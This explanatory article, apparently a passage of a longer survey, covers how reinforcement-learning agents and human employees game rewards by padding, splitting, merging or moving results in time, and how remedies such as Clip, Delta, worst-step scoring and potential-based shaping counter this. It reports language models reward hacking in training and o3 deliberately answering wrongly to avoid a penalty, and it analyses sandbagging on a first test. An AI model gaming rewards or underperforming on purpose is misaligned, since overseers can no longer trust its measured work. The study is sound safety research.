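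Gao and colleagues tested two familiar countermeasures on deliberately padded solutions: dividing the rewards by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step. Under both, a padded solution could still receive a higher reward than the original if the padding repeated the last sentence enough times. Repeating a step raises the average whenever that step scores above it. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7, but repeating the first step four more times raises the average to 0.83.

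Their own remedies limit the total. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and gives step k, whose score is sₖ, the reward

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

Each step earns its score minus a threshold, capped at zero, so the total cannot exceed zero however many steps there are. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and an empty step that scores 0.13 loses 0.67. Splitting a good step into several good ones has no effect. The model can still gain by merging two poor steps into one. It can also avoid all losses by leaving the answer blank, so the reward for the final answer must give it a reason to do any work.

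The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next one, sₖ − sₖ₊₁. The last step earns nothing, because the final-answer reward covers it, and the one before it keeps its full score. For a solution with K steps, the total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₖ₋₂ − sₖ₋₁) + sₖ₋₁ = s₁, with k = K

The rewards form a telescoping sum equal to the first score, which is at most 1. If the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8, which total 0.9. If the model inserts two useless steps after the second step, and each scores 0.2, the rewards become 0.2, 0.5, 0, −0.6 and 0.8, which still total 0.9. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in a measure of progress, but Delta subtracts the later score from the earlier one instead of the reverse.

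Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, which add up to sₖ for step k. If it used only the total over all steps, the model would have no reason to improve any step after the first. A step's credit therefore depends on its own score and the final answer, and later padding does not increase it. But this method also does not penalise a needless step that scores well.

The smallest model's accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta, and 31.4% with both. The two mechanisms removed the harm that step scores had done, but the gain over the final-answer reward alone was less than a point, and for the strongest of the six models it was 0.2 points.

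Gao and colleagues clip the scores before taking differences, so the sum of the differences still telescopes and splitting a result doesn't raise it. If a developer caps the differences instead, splitting can raise the total reward. With a cap of 0.3, one action that improves the situation by 0.5 earns 0.3, while two actions that each improve it by 0.25 together earn 0.5.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cap of this kind for agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The paper compares capped and uncapped reward totals for 57,600 attempts from three training runs. The cap lowered the total by more than 0.05 in only about 3% of attempts, so the agents had little to gain from avoiding it. The paper does not claim that the capped reward is immune to gaming.

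### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores is the main mistake. Their scorer gave wrong steps negative scores, so extra steps did not always raise the total, but training on the sum still failed. In one example from training, a solution had three planning steps, which scored high, followed by six steps of flawed calculation, which lost points. Summed credit made planning more likely and calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model.

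Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of a solution's step scores with their minimum, min(r₁, …, rₙ). Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one has that score as its return, and every later step has a return of zero. If the scores are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, the returns are −0.5, −0.5 and 0.

An additional step can lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. Cutting up good steps therefore gains nothing as long as the worst step keeps its score. The training code uses an approximation, which multiplies each score by a weight

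exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and adds up the results. At very small values of T, the worst step gets all the weight. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which leaves a small gain from splitting when the scores are close together. A step scoring 0.5 with three others at 0.9 gives a total of 0.52, and cutting those three into twelve raises it to 0.57. With a worst score of −0.5, the good steps would have almost no weight.

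Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 49.3% without using any known answers, slightly above the 48.3% for a reward based only on correct final answers. It also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so a later collapse does not lower them.

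Several failures remained, two involving too few steps. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward as a baseline, and the model learned to write a single enormous step. Global step-reward has the same bias towards merging. Cheng and colleagues removed the bias from their method by calculating the baseline over tokens.

In the other failure, around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it gave such openings high scores without seeing that no solution followed. A further step could lower the minimum score but not raise it, so the model gained no reward by continuing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the scorer alone.

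Adding the correct final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the 5-point lead over the final-answer reward came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other models.

When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, even the combination collapsed. Long, repetitive solutions that ended in a correct answer appeared at step 361, and accuracy fell sharply within five updates. Treating such solutions as wrong did not help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

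*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested the worst-step method with other scorers and found that its success depended heavily on which one was used. With a scorer trained in the standard way on labelled steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while a smaller model lasted several hundred. A scorer trained without labels was more robust, and with it the smaller model scored 4 points higher than when rewarded for correct final answers. Training a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended in reward hacking with either scorer.

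### Tool calls as results

For agents that use search engines, databases or calculators, the tool call is a more natural unit to reward than the reasoning step, because each call leaves a record. Agents can still inflate the number of calls.

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions using 137 tools. Each question came with a checked list of the calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average. Some of their rewards measure recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made. Recall alone doesn't penalize extra calls, so a model can raise it by calling tools indiscriminately. The researchers list excessive tool calls and attempts that never finish among the failures that different reward designs caused.

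To discourage extra calls, Dariani and colleagues also define rewards that include precision, the share of the model's calls that were necessary. These rewards combine precision with recall in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × matching calls / (calls made + calls needed)

An agent that makes exactly the three calls it needs has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 1. If it makes 12 calls that include those three, its recall is still 1, but its F1 falls to 6/15, or 0.4.

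Whether this stops repetition depends on how the formula counts calls. Dariani and colleagues define one reward using the set of tool names, so ten calls to the same tool count once. Another uses a list of the calls and also compares their inputs, so every repeat lowers the score.

Two other projects deduct points directly for extra calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises calls beyond a budget that grows with the number of calls the task requires and leaves some room for exploration. Its reward for covering the required calls checks only the names of the inputs, so an agent can earn full credit for coverage with the wrong values. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) lists in advance the pieces of evidence a question requires. Only the first call aimed at each piece earns credit, and any further call aimed at the same piece loses points.

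These methods all need a reference list of calls or evidence. Without one, a developer can ask a judge model whether the agent worked well, but the agent can then imitate good habits to earn the reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the same test command several times to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest code. The paper's solution is to use programs that check for repetition and similar tricks and score each call −1 or 0. As with Clip, the agent cannot accumulate points because the reward is never positive. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) likewise penalises calls that a judge labels unnecessary and gives no reward for the others.

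A reward based on differences can also work without the reference list, though it still needs the correct answer. *TRACE* (2026) uses a separate, fixed model to estimate how probable the correct answer is before and after each search. The main part of the reward is the change between the two estimates. A redundant search that doesn't change the estimate adds nothing to this part, and splitting one useful search into three leaves the total change the same. *TACO* (2026) compares estimates with and without a tool's output and reports that the difference is harder to game than a single estimate.

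### What each remedy leaves open

The table compares the remedies on a solution with three correct steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong step that scores 0.3. The model can leave the steps as they are, split the three correct ones into twelve that also score 0.9 each, or merge everything into one step. The last column assumes that the scorer detects the mistake and gives the merged step 0.3.

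| Reward | Four steps | Thirteen steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.0 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Sum, minus 0.5 per step | 1.0 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum, minus 1 per step | −1.0 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Worst step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct final answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip, Delta and the worst-step rule all remove the gain from splitting here. If the scorer misses the mistake and gives the single step 0.9, the reward rises to 0 under Clip and to 0.9 under the worst-step rule, so merging earns more than splitting under both. It doesn't under Delta, which leaves out the last step.

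A penalty per step is harder to set. With a penalty of 0.5, splitting still raises the reward, and with a penalty of 1, the single step earns the most. Only a penalty equal to the score of a good step, 0.9 in this example, gives all three versions the same reward. Clip in effect subtracts 0.8 from each step's score and caps the result at zero, and the cap makes it less sensitive to the exact number.

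Discouraging calls or steps can also go too far. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. Its reward for tool use gave full marks to attempts with no tool calls, and the model stopped using tools altogether. Adding a bonus for attempts with at least one call solved the problem. Splitting cannot multiply this bonus, since extra calls add nothing to it, but a single pointless call still earns it.

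When only the final answer is rewarded, the number of steps doesn't affect the reward, but the reward is a weaker signal. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts at mathematics problems. In 88% of them, at least one step was correct before the first error, and on average the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. A final-answer reward gives no credit for these correct steps. It also doesn't discourage waste, because an agent that makes five unnecessary calls and answers correctly gets the same reward as one that makes none.

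Liu and colleagues use the scorer only to find the first error, and they give a failed attempt one fixed reward for the correct steps before it, however many there are. They compare this with an earlier method that rewards the fraction of steps before the first error, which can be inflated in the same way as the step-augmented reward. Their own method still leaves some room for padding, because training gives the fixed credit to every token in the correct beginning, so a longer beginning means more reinforced text.

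Another compromise is to reward steps early in training and only outcomes later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) first trained a video-editing agent with a constant weight on its step rewards. After 30 updates, the step rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent went on gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The average score was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the early step rewards brought little measurable improvement. But they made the agent reason at greater length and review its work more often.

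*Cliff* (2026), which also trains on the position of the first mistake, calculates when a wrong answer could gain from a longer correct beginning. Let A be the credit for a correct answer, λ the fraction of A that each token in the correct beginning of a wrong answer receives, and b the baseline. Each extra token in that beginning adds λA − b, so lengthening it gains nothing if λ is no greater than b/A. In the experiments, b was only about 0.05, and the researchers set λ to zero.

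They do not consider this strict condition essential, because a longer correct beginning may contain real progress. A formula based only on length gives the same reward to twelve useful steps as to three that the model has split into twelve, so the scorer has to tell these cases apart.

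## How do targets and test periods cause results to be moved in time?

Splitting changes how many results an agent reports, while moving changes only the test period in which they count. Let g(n) be the reward for a period with n results. If n₁ results would count in the first period and n₂ in the second, the agent gains by pushing one back when

g(n₂ + 1) − g(n₂) > g(n₁) − g(n₁ − 1)

The left side is what the result adds to the second period's reward, and the right side is what it adds to the first period's. An agent that discounts later rewards multiplies the left side by γ. An agent can also gain by moving a result from the second period to the first, when the result would add more to the first period's reward. With a flat reward per result and no discounting, a result adds the same amount in either period, so the agent gains nothing by moving it.

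### Thresholds, caps and moving targets

The table shows four rules under which an agent can raise its total points over two weeks by moving one or two bug fixes. Each fix earns 10 points unless the rule sets a different amount, and the figures are not discounted.

| Rule | Fixes in each week | Points | After moving | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 extra points for at least five fixes | 2, then 4 | 60 | 1, then 5 | 80 |
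| At most 50 points a week | 7, then 3 | 80 | 5, then 5 | 100 |
| 20 points for each fix after the fifth | 6, then 4 | 110 | 7, then 3 | 120 |
| 10 points for each fix above a moving target | 6, then 4 | 10 | 5, then 5 | 15 |

As in the earlier example, an agent just short of a threshold moves a fix earlier, and one that has passed it delays spare fixes. In the first row, the agent cannot reach the threshold in the first week, so it delays a fix to reach it in the second.

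Once an agent reaches a weekly cap, further fixes earn it nothing that week, so it spreads its fixes out. It delays some if the first week is over the cap, and does some earlier if the second week would be. If the rate rises with the weekly total, the agent instead earns most by concentrating its fixes in one week.

Under the last rule, the agent also loses 10 points for each fix below the target. The target starts at 4 and then moves halfway to the number of fixes in the latest week. Six fixes in the first week raise it to 5, but five raise it only to 4.5, so the agent gains by delaying a fix.

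### Executive bonuses

Company bonus plans often have both a threshold and a cap. Standard Oil of California's plan for 1980 set aside 2% of the company's income above 6% of its invested capital for bonuses. Gulf Oil's plan set aside 6% of earnings above a similar threshold, but never more than 10% of the dividends the company paid. In *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, Healy (1984) asked whether managers under such plans moved earnings from one year to another.

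Managers can move earnings between years through accruals, the differences between reported earnings and cash from operations. For example, a manager can speed up or delay a delivery at the end of the year, or choose how quickly to write off a machine. Healy assumes that the adjustments a manager chooses cancel out over time, so they change only which year earnings appear in.

Suppose a plan pays a manager 2% of earnings above $100 million, ignores earnings above $150 million, and the manager can shift $10 million between years. If the company would earn $80 million this year and $120 million next year, the bonuses are zero and $400,000. Shifting $10 million into next year raises the second bonus to $600,000 and leaves the first at zero. This is called "taking a bath". If the company would instead earn $160 million this year, the same shift also adds $200,000, because the last $10 million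 is above the cap. When this year's earnings are between the threshold and the cap, the manager does better to report earnings early, since a bonus now is more certain than one next year.

Healy tested these predictions on 94 large US industrial companies. His data covered 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980, of which 447 had a cap. The clearest pattern was in inventory accruals, which raised reported earnings in 80% of the company-years between the bounds, 69% of those above the cap and 59% of those below the threshold.

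The result for thresholds is less certain than it looks, because Healy classed companies as below the threshold using reported earnings, which already include accruals. A company with negative accruals for ordinary reasons was more likely to land in that group. Among plans without a cap, negative accruals were about as common below the threshold (62%) as above it (64%), although the average accrual was lower below the threshold.

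Above the cap, an unexpected rise in demand can also look much like a manager deferring earnings, because it brings in cash and reduces inventory. Healy therefore compared companies with similar cash flows but different plans. In nine of ten groups, companies above a cap had lower accruals than companies whose plans had no cap. When the capped companies were below their cap, they had higher accruals in nine of ten groups. This reversal is what one would expect if managers were moving earnings between years, provided the capped and uncapped companies were otherwise alike.

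Managers did not seem to change their accounting methods for the same purpose. Healy suggests that changing a method is a less practical way to shift earnings, since companies rarely switch back and forth from year to year.

### Sales at the end of the year

Salespeople can change when customers order as well as when sales are recorded. *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts* (Oyer, 1998) found that US manufacturers from 1985 to 1992 sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, even after accounting for seasonal changes over the calendar year. A rise followed by a similar fall suggests that salespeople pulled orders forward to meet annual quotas.

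But Oyer had only company-wide sales figures and had to assume what the companies' contracts looked like. Extra effort before a deadline also raises sales. And the company's total does not change if one salesperson pulls an order forward while another, who has already met the quota, pushes one back.

Records of individual salespeople can separate these effects better. One set covers 2,570 salespeople at a Fortune 500 office equipment maker from January 1999 to December 2001. They earned about half their pay through incentives, including a bonus for meeting each of three quarterly quotas, a larger bonus for meeting the annual quota, and a higher commission rate for exceeding it.

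For whole sales forces, the January dip in revenue offsets only 41% of the December rise when the estimate accounts for quarterly bonuses. A simpler estimate puts revenue about 20% above normal in December and 29% below normal in January, which seems to confirm that orders moved. But it counts the ends of the other quarters as normal months, although bonuses raised sales then too.

The January dip nearly disappears when each salesperson's revenue is compared with that person's own normal level and distance from quota. On that comparison, revenue per salesperson was about $62,000 above normal in December and $6,300 below normal in January, so at most about a tenth of the rise seems to have come from January's sales. The January estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval from $12,300 below normal to $300 above. Salespeople close to their quotas produced more, while those with almost no chance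 of meeting them did not. This evidence suggests that the bonuses mainly changed effort rather than the timing of sales.

The comparison can detect moved orders only in the month after a deadline, so it would miss an order that a salesperson brought forward from March to December. The company's customers may also have made orders hard to move. Independent dealers had no similar reason to sell more at the end of a quarter, but they also sold more then, perhaps because customers were spending the rest of their budgets.

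Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found much more gaming at a large vendor of business software, where the commission rate rose with sales. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they gained by closing a deal, and this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives an example of such a scale, which pays 2% for $100,000 of sales in a quarter, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million, and up to 25% for $8 million. If each rate applies to all of the quarter's sales, two $500,000 deals earn a total of $50,000 in separate quarters, but $80,000 in the same quarter.

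The salesperson can offer a discount to persuade the customer to change the date. At a commission rate of 8%, a $10,000 discount costs the vendor $10,000 in revenue but the salesperson only $800, as long as total sales stay above the $1 million needed for that rate. The vendor therefore loses more than the extra commission, and a study that looked only for a rise and fall in sales could miss the lost revenue.

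### Job-training centres and the 90-day rule

An agent can also gain by moving its failures. Under a US law of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged adults, and centres that exceeded their performance standards received somewhat larger budgets. For about the first decade, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case, and centres could choose that day.

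In an earlier version of the programme, some centres kept cases open for two or three years after their last contact with the trainee. The Department of Labor then required centres to close a case once a trainee had received no training for 90 days. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that centres tended to close a case when training ended if the trainee had a job, and otherwise to wait until the trainee found work or the last permitted day arrived. If centres had closed every case when training ended, the measured employment rate would have been 20% lower on average.

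Some of this difference reflects real jobs that people found during the 90 days. How centres behave at the end of the fiscal year is better evidence of gaming. Suppose a centre must reach an employment rate of 64%, and 65 of the 100 people whose cases it has closed had jobs. It also has ten unemployed people who have finished training. If it closes their cases this year, its rate falls to 65/110, or 59%, and it loses the award. It can keep the award by closing their cases next year instead, if the 90-day rule allows.

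A centre with 80 successes out of 100 would still reach 73% after closing the ten cases, and a centre with 50 would miss the standard either way. Both do better to close the cases now and start the next year without them. Courty and Marschke found that centres doing very well or very badly did close the cases of unemployed trainees sooner than centres near the standard. It's hard to explain this by the trainees' needs, which don't depend on how close the centre is to its target.

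Centres that gamed the most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, and Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that gaming harmed the programme's true goal. They argue that watching the caseload for the best closing date took staff time away from training. But weaker centres would also have more failures to hide, so the correlation alone does not show how much of the difference gaming caused.

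In 1990, the department began to phase in measures of employment over the three months after a case closed. Two of them, weeks worked and total earnings, depended less on any single day. Courty and Marschke later surveyed the centres, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said that staff had begun to monitor people through the follow-up period. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep people until the third month. All the administrators said that contact stopped after that. The longer period left centres less room to choose a favourable date, but it also gave them a new date to aim for.

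### The ratchet effect

A target based on past performance can lead an agent to produce less, as well as to change when it delivers. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses an enterprise that must weigh the reward for doing better now against the more ambitious targets it will receive later. The classic case is a Soviet factory whose planners raised its quota after a good year. Holding back performance to avoid higher targets is called the ratchet effect.

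With the moving target in the table, an extra fix this week earns 10 points. It also raises next week's target by half a fix, the following week's by a quarter, and so on. At a discount factor of 0.9 per week, these increases cost the agent 4.5 points, then 2.0, then 0.9, for a total of 8.2. The fix is therefore worth only 1.8 points, and the agent has no reason to make one that takes more effort than that. In general, if the target moves a fraction λ of the way to the latest result and the stated reward is b, an extra result is worth

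b(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + λγ)

A patient agent holds back more than an impatient one, since a γ close to 1 makes this value close to zero.

The same calculation shows when a ratchet encourages delay. If the scheme goes on forever, a finished fix is worth 1.8 points whether the agent reports it this week or next. Waiting only discounts those points by another week, so the agent produces less but reports what it has finished. If the agent knows when the scheme will end, a fix reported in the last week raises no later target and earns the full 10 points. A fix finished 16 weeks earlier is then worth slightly more if the agent saves it for the last week than if it reports it immediately.

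People do hold back in laboratory versions of this problem. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects when firms and workers had no alternative partners. A worker who can leave is harder to exploit with a higher target, and competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effects, whether conditions favoured firms or workers.

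Targets can rise without anyone holding back. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, finds strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to find their next target easier, so the paper rejects the ratchet hypothesis. A higher target can be easier to meet when the manager's lasting improvement is larger than the rise in the target. In the example, λ is how far the target moves towards the result, but the incentive to hold back also depends on whether the payer treats the result as evidence of what the agent can do in future.

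### Fixing the baseline in advance

The payer can remove the ratchet by fixing all future targets before work begins. If the target in the table stays at 4, the agent earns 20 points in total whether it delivers five fixes each week or six in the first week and four in the second. But the payer learns from good results and will be tempted to use what it has learned. Laffont and Tirole (1988) study contracts in which the parties cannot commit to future terms. They note that people with discretion can use information that others have revealed, so an agent has to consider how its performance might later be used against it.

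Trust may partly replace a binding promise. In research by Bol and Lill, reported in Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, managers who had trusting relationships with their subordinates did not raise targets unfairly, and the subordinates kept performing after meeting their targets.

A fixed target can also become far too easy or too hard as conditions change. The payer can adjust it based on how others in similar roles perform. IESE Business School (2015) describes a five-year study of a travel company with hundreds of branches, in which Aranda, Arellano and Dávila found that targets worked best when they reflected the performance of such peers.

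A peer baseline removes an agent's individual reason to hold back results only if the baseline excludes that agent's own results. If the payer averages ten agents including the one it is assessing, an extra result still raises that agent's next target by a tenth of a result. The agents could also hold back together. Copies of one AI model, trained on the same rewards, might do so without communicating, because training would teach them the same habit.

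### Paying the same rate in every period

A linear reward is a fixed amount plus a fixed rate per result, with no threshold or cap. In the original bug-fixing example, an agent that disclosed honestly earned 120 points for ten fixes. At a flat 12 points per fix, it would earn the same 120 whether it delivered six fixes in one period and four in the other, or five in each.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the best-known theoretical argument for linear rewards in 1987. Their agent works continuously, watches its total grow, and can change its effort at any time. A payment at the end depends on how the total has developed. They show that the best scheme for the payer is linear in the final total, under some strong assumptions:

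- The agent's attitude to risk does not depend on how much it has already earned.
- The cost of effort and the influence of luck are the same throughout.
- The agent can change the average rate at which the total grows, but not the amount of luck.

Under these assumptions, the agent faces the same problem at every moment, so the payer has no reason to offer a stronger incentive at one time than at another. A threshold gives a very strong incentive to an agent just below it and a weak one to an agent who has already passed it.

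The argument is mainly about effort, but a constant rate also removes the gain from moving results between periods. If the rate rises over time, the agent again has a reason to wait. A linear reward also leaves a reason to hold results back if it is measured against a target that rises with past results (the ratchet effect). An agent that discounts later points has a small reason to submit results early, perhaps before checking them properly.

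Thresholds can still be worth having when the assumptions fail. Other models favour quotas when the payer can't charge the agent for poor results, because a quota lets the payer reserve the reward for totals that are unlikely without hard work. At the office-equipment company, the bonuses seem to have increased sales by much more than the amount they shifted between periods. Replacing such bonuses with a flat rate might stop some timing games but also lose some real work. For a system that can easily shift its results, the flat rate is safer.

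### Rolling, random and undisclosed periods

A payer can keep a threshold but make the exact timing of results matter less by using overlapping periods. For example, the payer could replace the weekly bonus of 20 points with a daily bonus of 20/7, or about 2.9 points, for each day on which the agent has delivered at least five fixes in the past seven days. Each fix then counts in seven periods. If the agent holds a fix from Sunday to Monday, it drops out of one period and enters another, so the agent gains at most 2.9 points instead of 20.

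Holding the fix for a full week can still gain the agent up to 20 points. With a rolling period, the possible gain grows with the length of the delay, but so do the discount and the risk that a rival finishes first. The rolling period works best when the agent would lose a lot by delaying for long.

Choosing the closing day at random has a similar effect. If a period is equally likely to close on any of seven days, a fix held for one day has a one-in-seven chance of falling into the next period. The expected gain is again at most 2.9 points.

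The payer must also keep the date secret until it has counted the results. If it announces that a period has closed, an agent that has already met the threshold can hold its spare fixes until the announcement. Secrecy does less to stop an agent below the threshold from pulling work forward, because the agent can rush from the start in case the period closes early.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed a related kind of opacity, in which an agent doesn't know how the payer will weigh two tasks. This uncertainty can lead a risk-averse agent to divide its effort more evenly, as insurance, but it also exposes the agent to more risk. Their argument is about tasks, so it supports secret closing dates only by analogy. Secret closing dates also expose agents to more risk, because two agents that deliver the same fixes on the same days may receive different rewards if their periods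 close on different days.

If the date is secret, the payer can also cheat by choosing a day on which the agent has just missed its target. The payer can prevent this by drawing the date at random in advance and leaving it with a third party. If the secret date is the same every time, a system trained over many rounds may learn it from the pattern of rewards. Drawing a new date for each period removes that pattern.

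### When a poor first test pays

If a system is rewarded for improving on its own earlier test score, it can increase the reward by scoring lower on the first test, as with the improvement bonus for successive drafts. Suppose a model could score 60 on the first test and 70 on the second. If it deliberately scores 40 on the first, its measured improvement rises from 10 points to 30. It has moved 20 points of existing ability into the rewarded period without learning anything extra.

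Suppose the payer gives a points for each point of the first score s₁ and b for each point of improvement to the second score s₂. The total is

as₁ + b(s₂ − s₁) = (a − b)s₁ + bs₂

The system gains from a poor first test if b is greater than a. If the two are equal, the first score cancels out and the system gains nothing by lowering it. Using an outside baseline, such as the score of an earlier model that is no longer being trained, can also keep the first score out of the reward. Running the first test before the system could know about the reward would help too, as long as later scores aren't used in the same way.

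A low first score can be due to chance rather than deliberate underperformance. If a model's scores vary by chance between 55 and 65, it might score 55 first and 65 later, and appear to have improved by 10 points with no change in ability. Repeating the first test and averaging the scores reduces this error, but the average will still be too low if the model holds back every time.

Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can lower their scores when high scores have consequences. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes chose wrong answers in a chemistry test after reading documents which implied that the developer would not release a model that scored too well. The model was avoiding a penalty for a high score, much as a company might withhold results above its cap because reporting them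 gains it nothing. The test offered no later reward for improvement, so it does not show a model moving a result from one test period to another.

To test whether a model would do poorly at first to show a larger gain later, a researcher could give it two scored tests, reward the gain between them, and compare its first score with that of an identical model that receives no reward for improvement. The training would also have to link the second test's reward to behaviour in the first, because otherwise it would not reinforce the poor start.

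## Why can a reward for progress pay a system to undo its own work?

A system that does badly on its first test can earn the reward for the extra improvement once, but if it can keep returning to its poor starting point, it can earn that reward each time. Suppose a system earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards a goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it moves ten metres forward and ten metres back, it earns 10 points and can start again from the same place. By repeating this, it can earn unlimited points without ever reaching the goal.

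### Circling bicycles, vibrating robots and dumped dirt

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away, so the system earns the reward for 60 metres of progress on every lap.

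A bicycle circling the goal at a constant distance never gets closer and would earn nothing, so some later papers can't be quite right when they say the bicycle circled the goal.

In another training story, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the story to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, and Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, also uses it in a lecture. Both sources tell it briefly and without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle story.

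The racing boat that hit the same targets repeatedly was also a real training experiment. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The boat didn't have to undo anything, because the game put the targets back.

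*Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by Russell and Norvig (1995), describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose owner measures success by the amount of dirt cleaned up. A clever robot would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. This is an induced error, like a bug that a programmer plants to fix later. Russell and Norvig point out that the owner wants a clean floor, but that it's harder to measure how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt.

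### Charging for every step back

The obvious remedy is to subtract as much reward for a step back as the system gained for the step forward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved a general version of this idea, now called potential-based shaping. "Shaping" means adding rewards that guide a system while it learns.

The designer first gives every state, meaning every situation the system can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. A higher potential usually means that the system is closer to its goal. When an action takes the system from state s to state s′, the designer adds

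F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem guarantees that every policy that is best under the original reward is also best with the addition, and that no other policy becomes best. It holds for any potential that depends only on the state, in tasks that go on forever with γ below 1. It also holds without discounting (γ = 1) if every policy eventually reaches the same final state, after which there are no more rewards.

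To see why, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one by its date:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and every later potential cancels in the same way. After N moves, the telescoping sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with discounting and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). In an undiscounted task with a single final state, the first term is that state's potential, whatever route the system took. In both cases, the addition changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. The same argument applies from any state, so the best action in each state also stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal because all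 returns shift equally.

In a small example from Klassen's lecture, a bicycle can be at any of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the last move, from the fourth position to the goal. Later points count as much as earlier ones. A designer who wants the bicycle to learn faster adds 3 points for each step forward. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal, the designer would also deduct 3 points for each step back.

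| Ride from the first position | No added reward | 3 for each step forward | 3 forward, −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth once on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Back and forth 20 times on the way | 57 | 126 | 66 |

Without the charge, each back-and-forth earns 3 points and loses 2, so the bicycle's total rises the longer it takes to finish. The charge restores the original loss of 2 points per back-and-forth. With it, all three totals are 9 points above the original ones, because the goal's potential is 9 points higher than the starting position's.

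### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an added reward can't be written as a difference in potential, it can lead the system to a worse policy in at least one task. The only other change they allow in every task is multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number.

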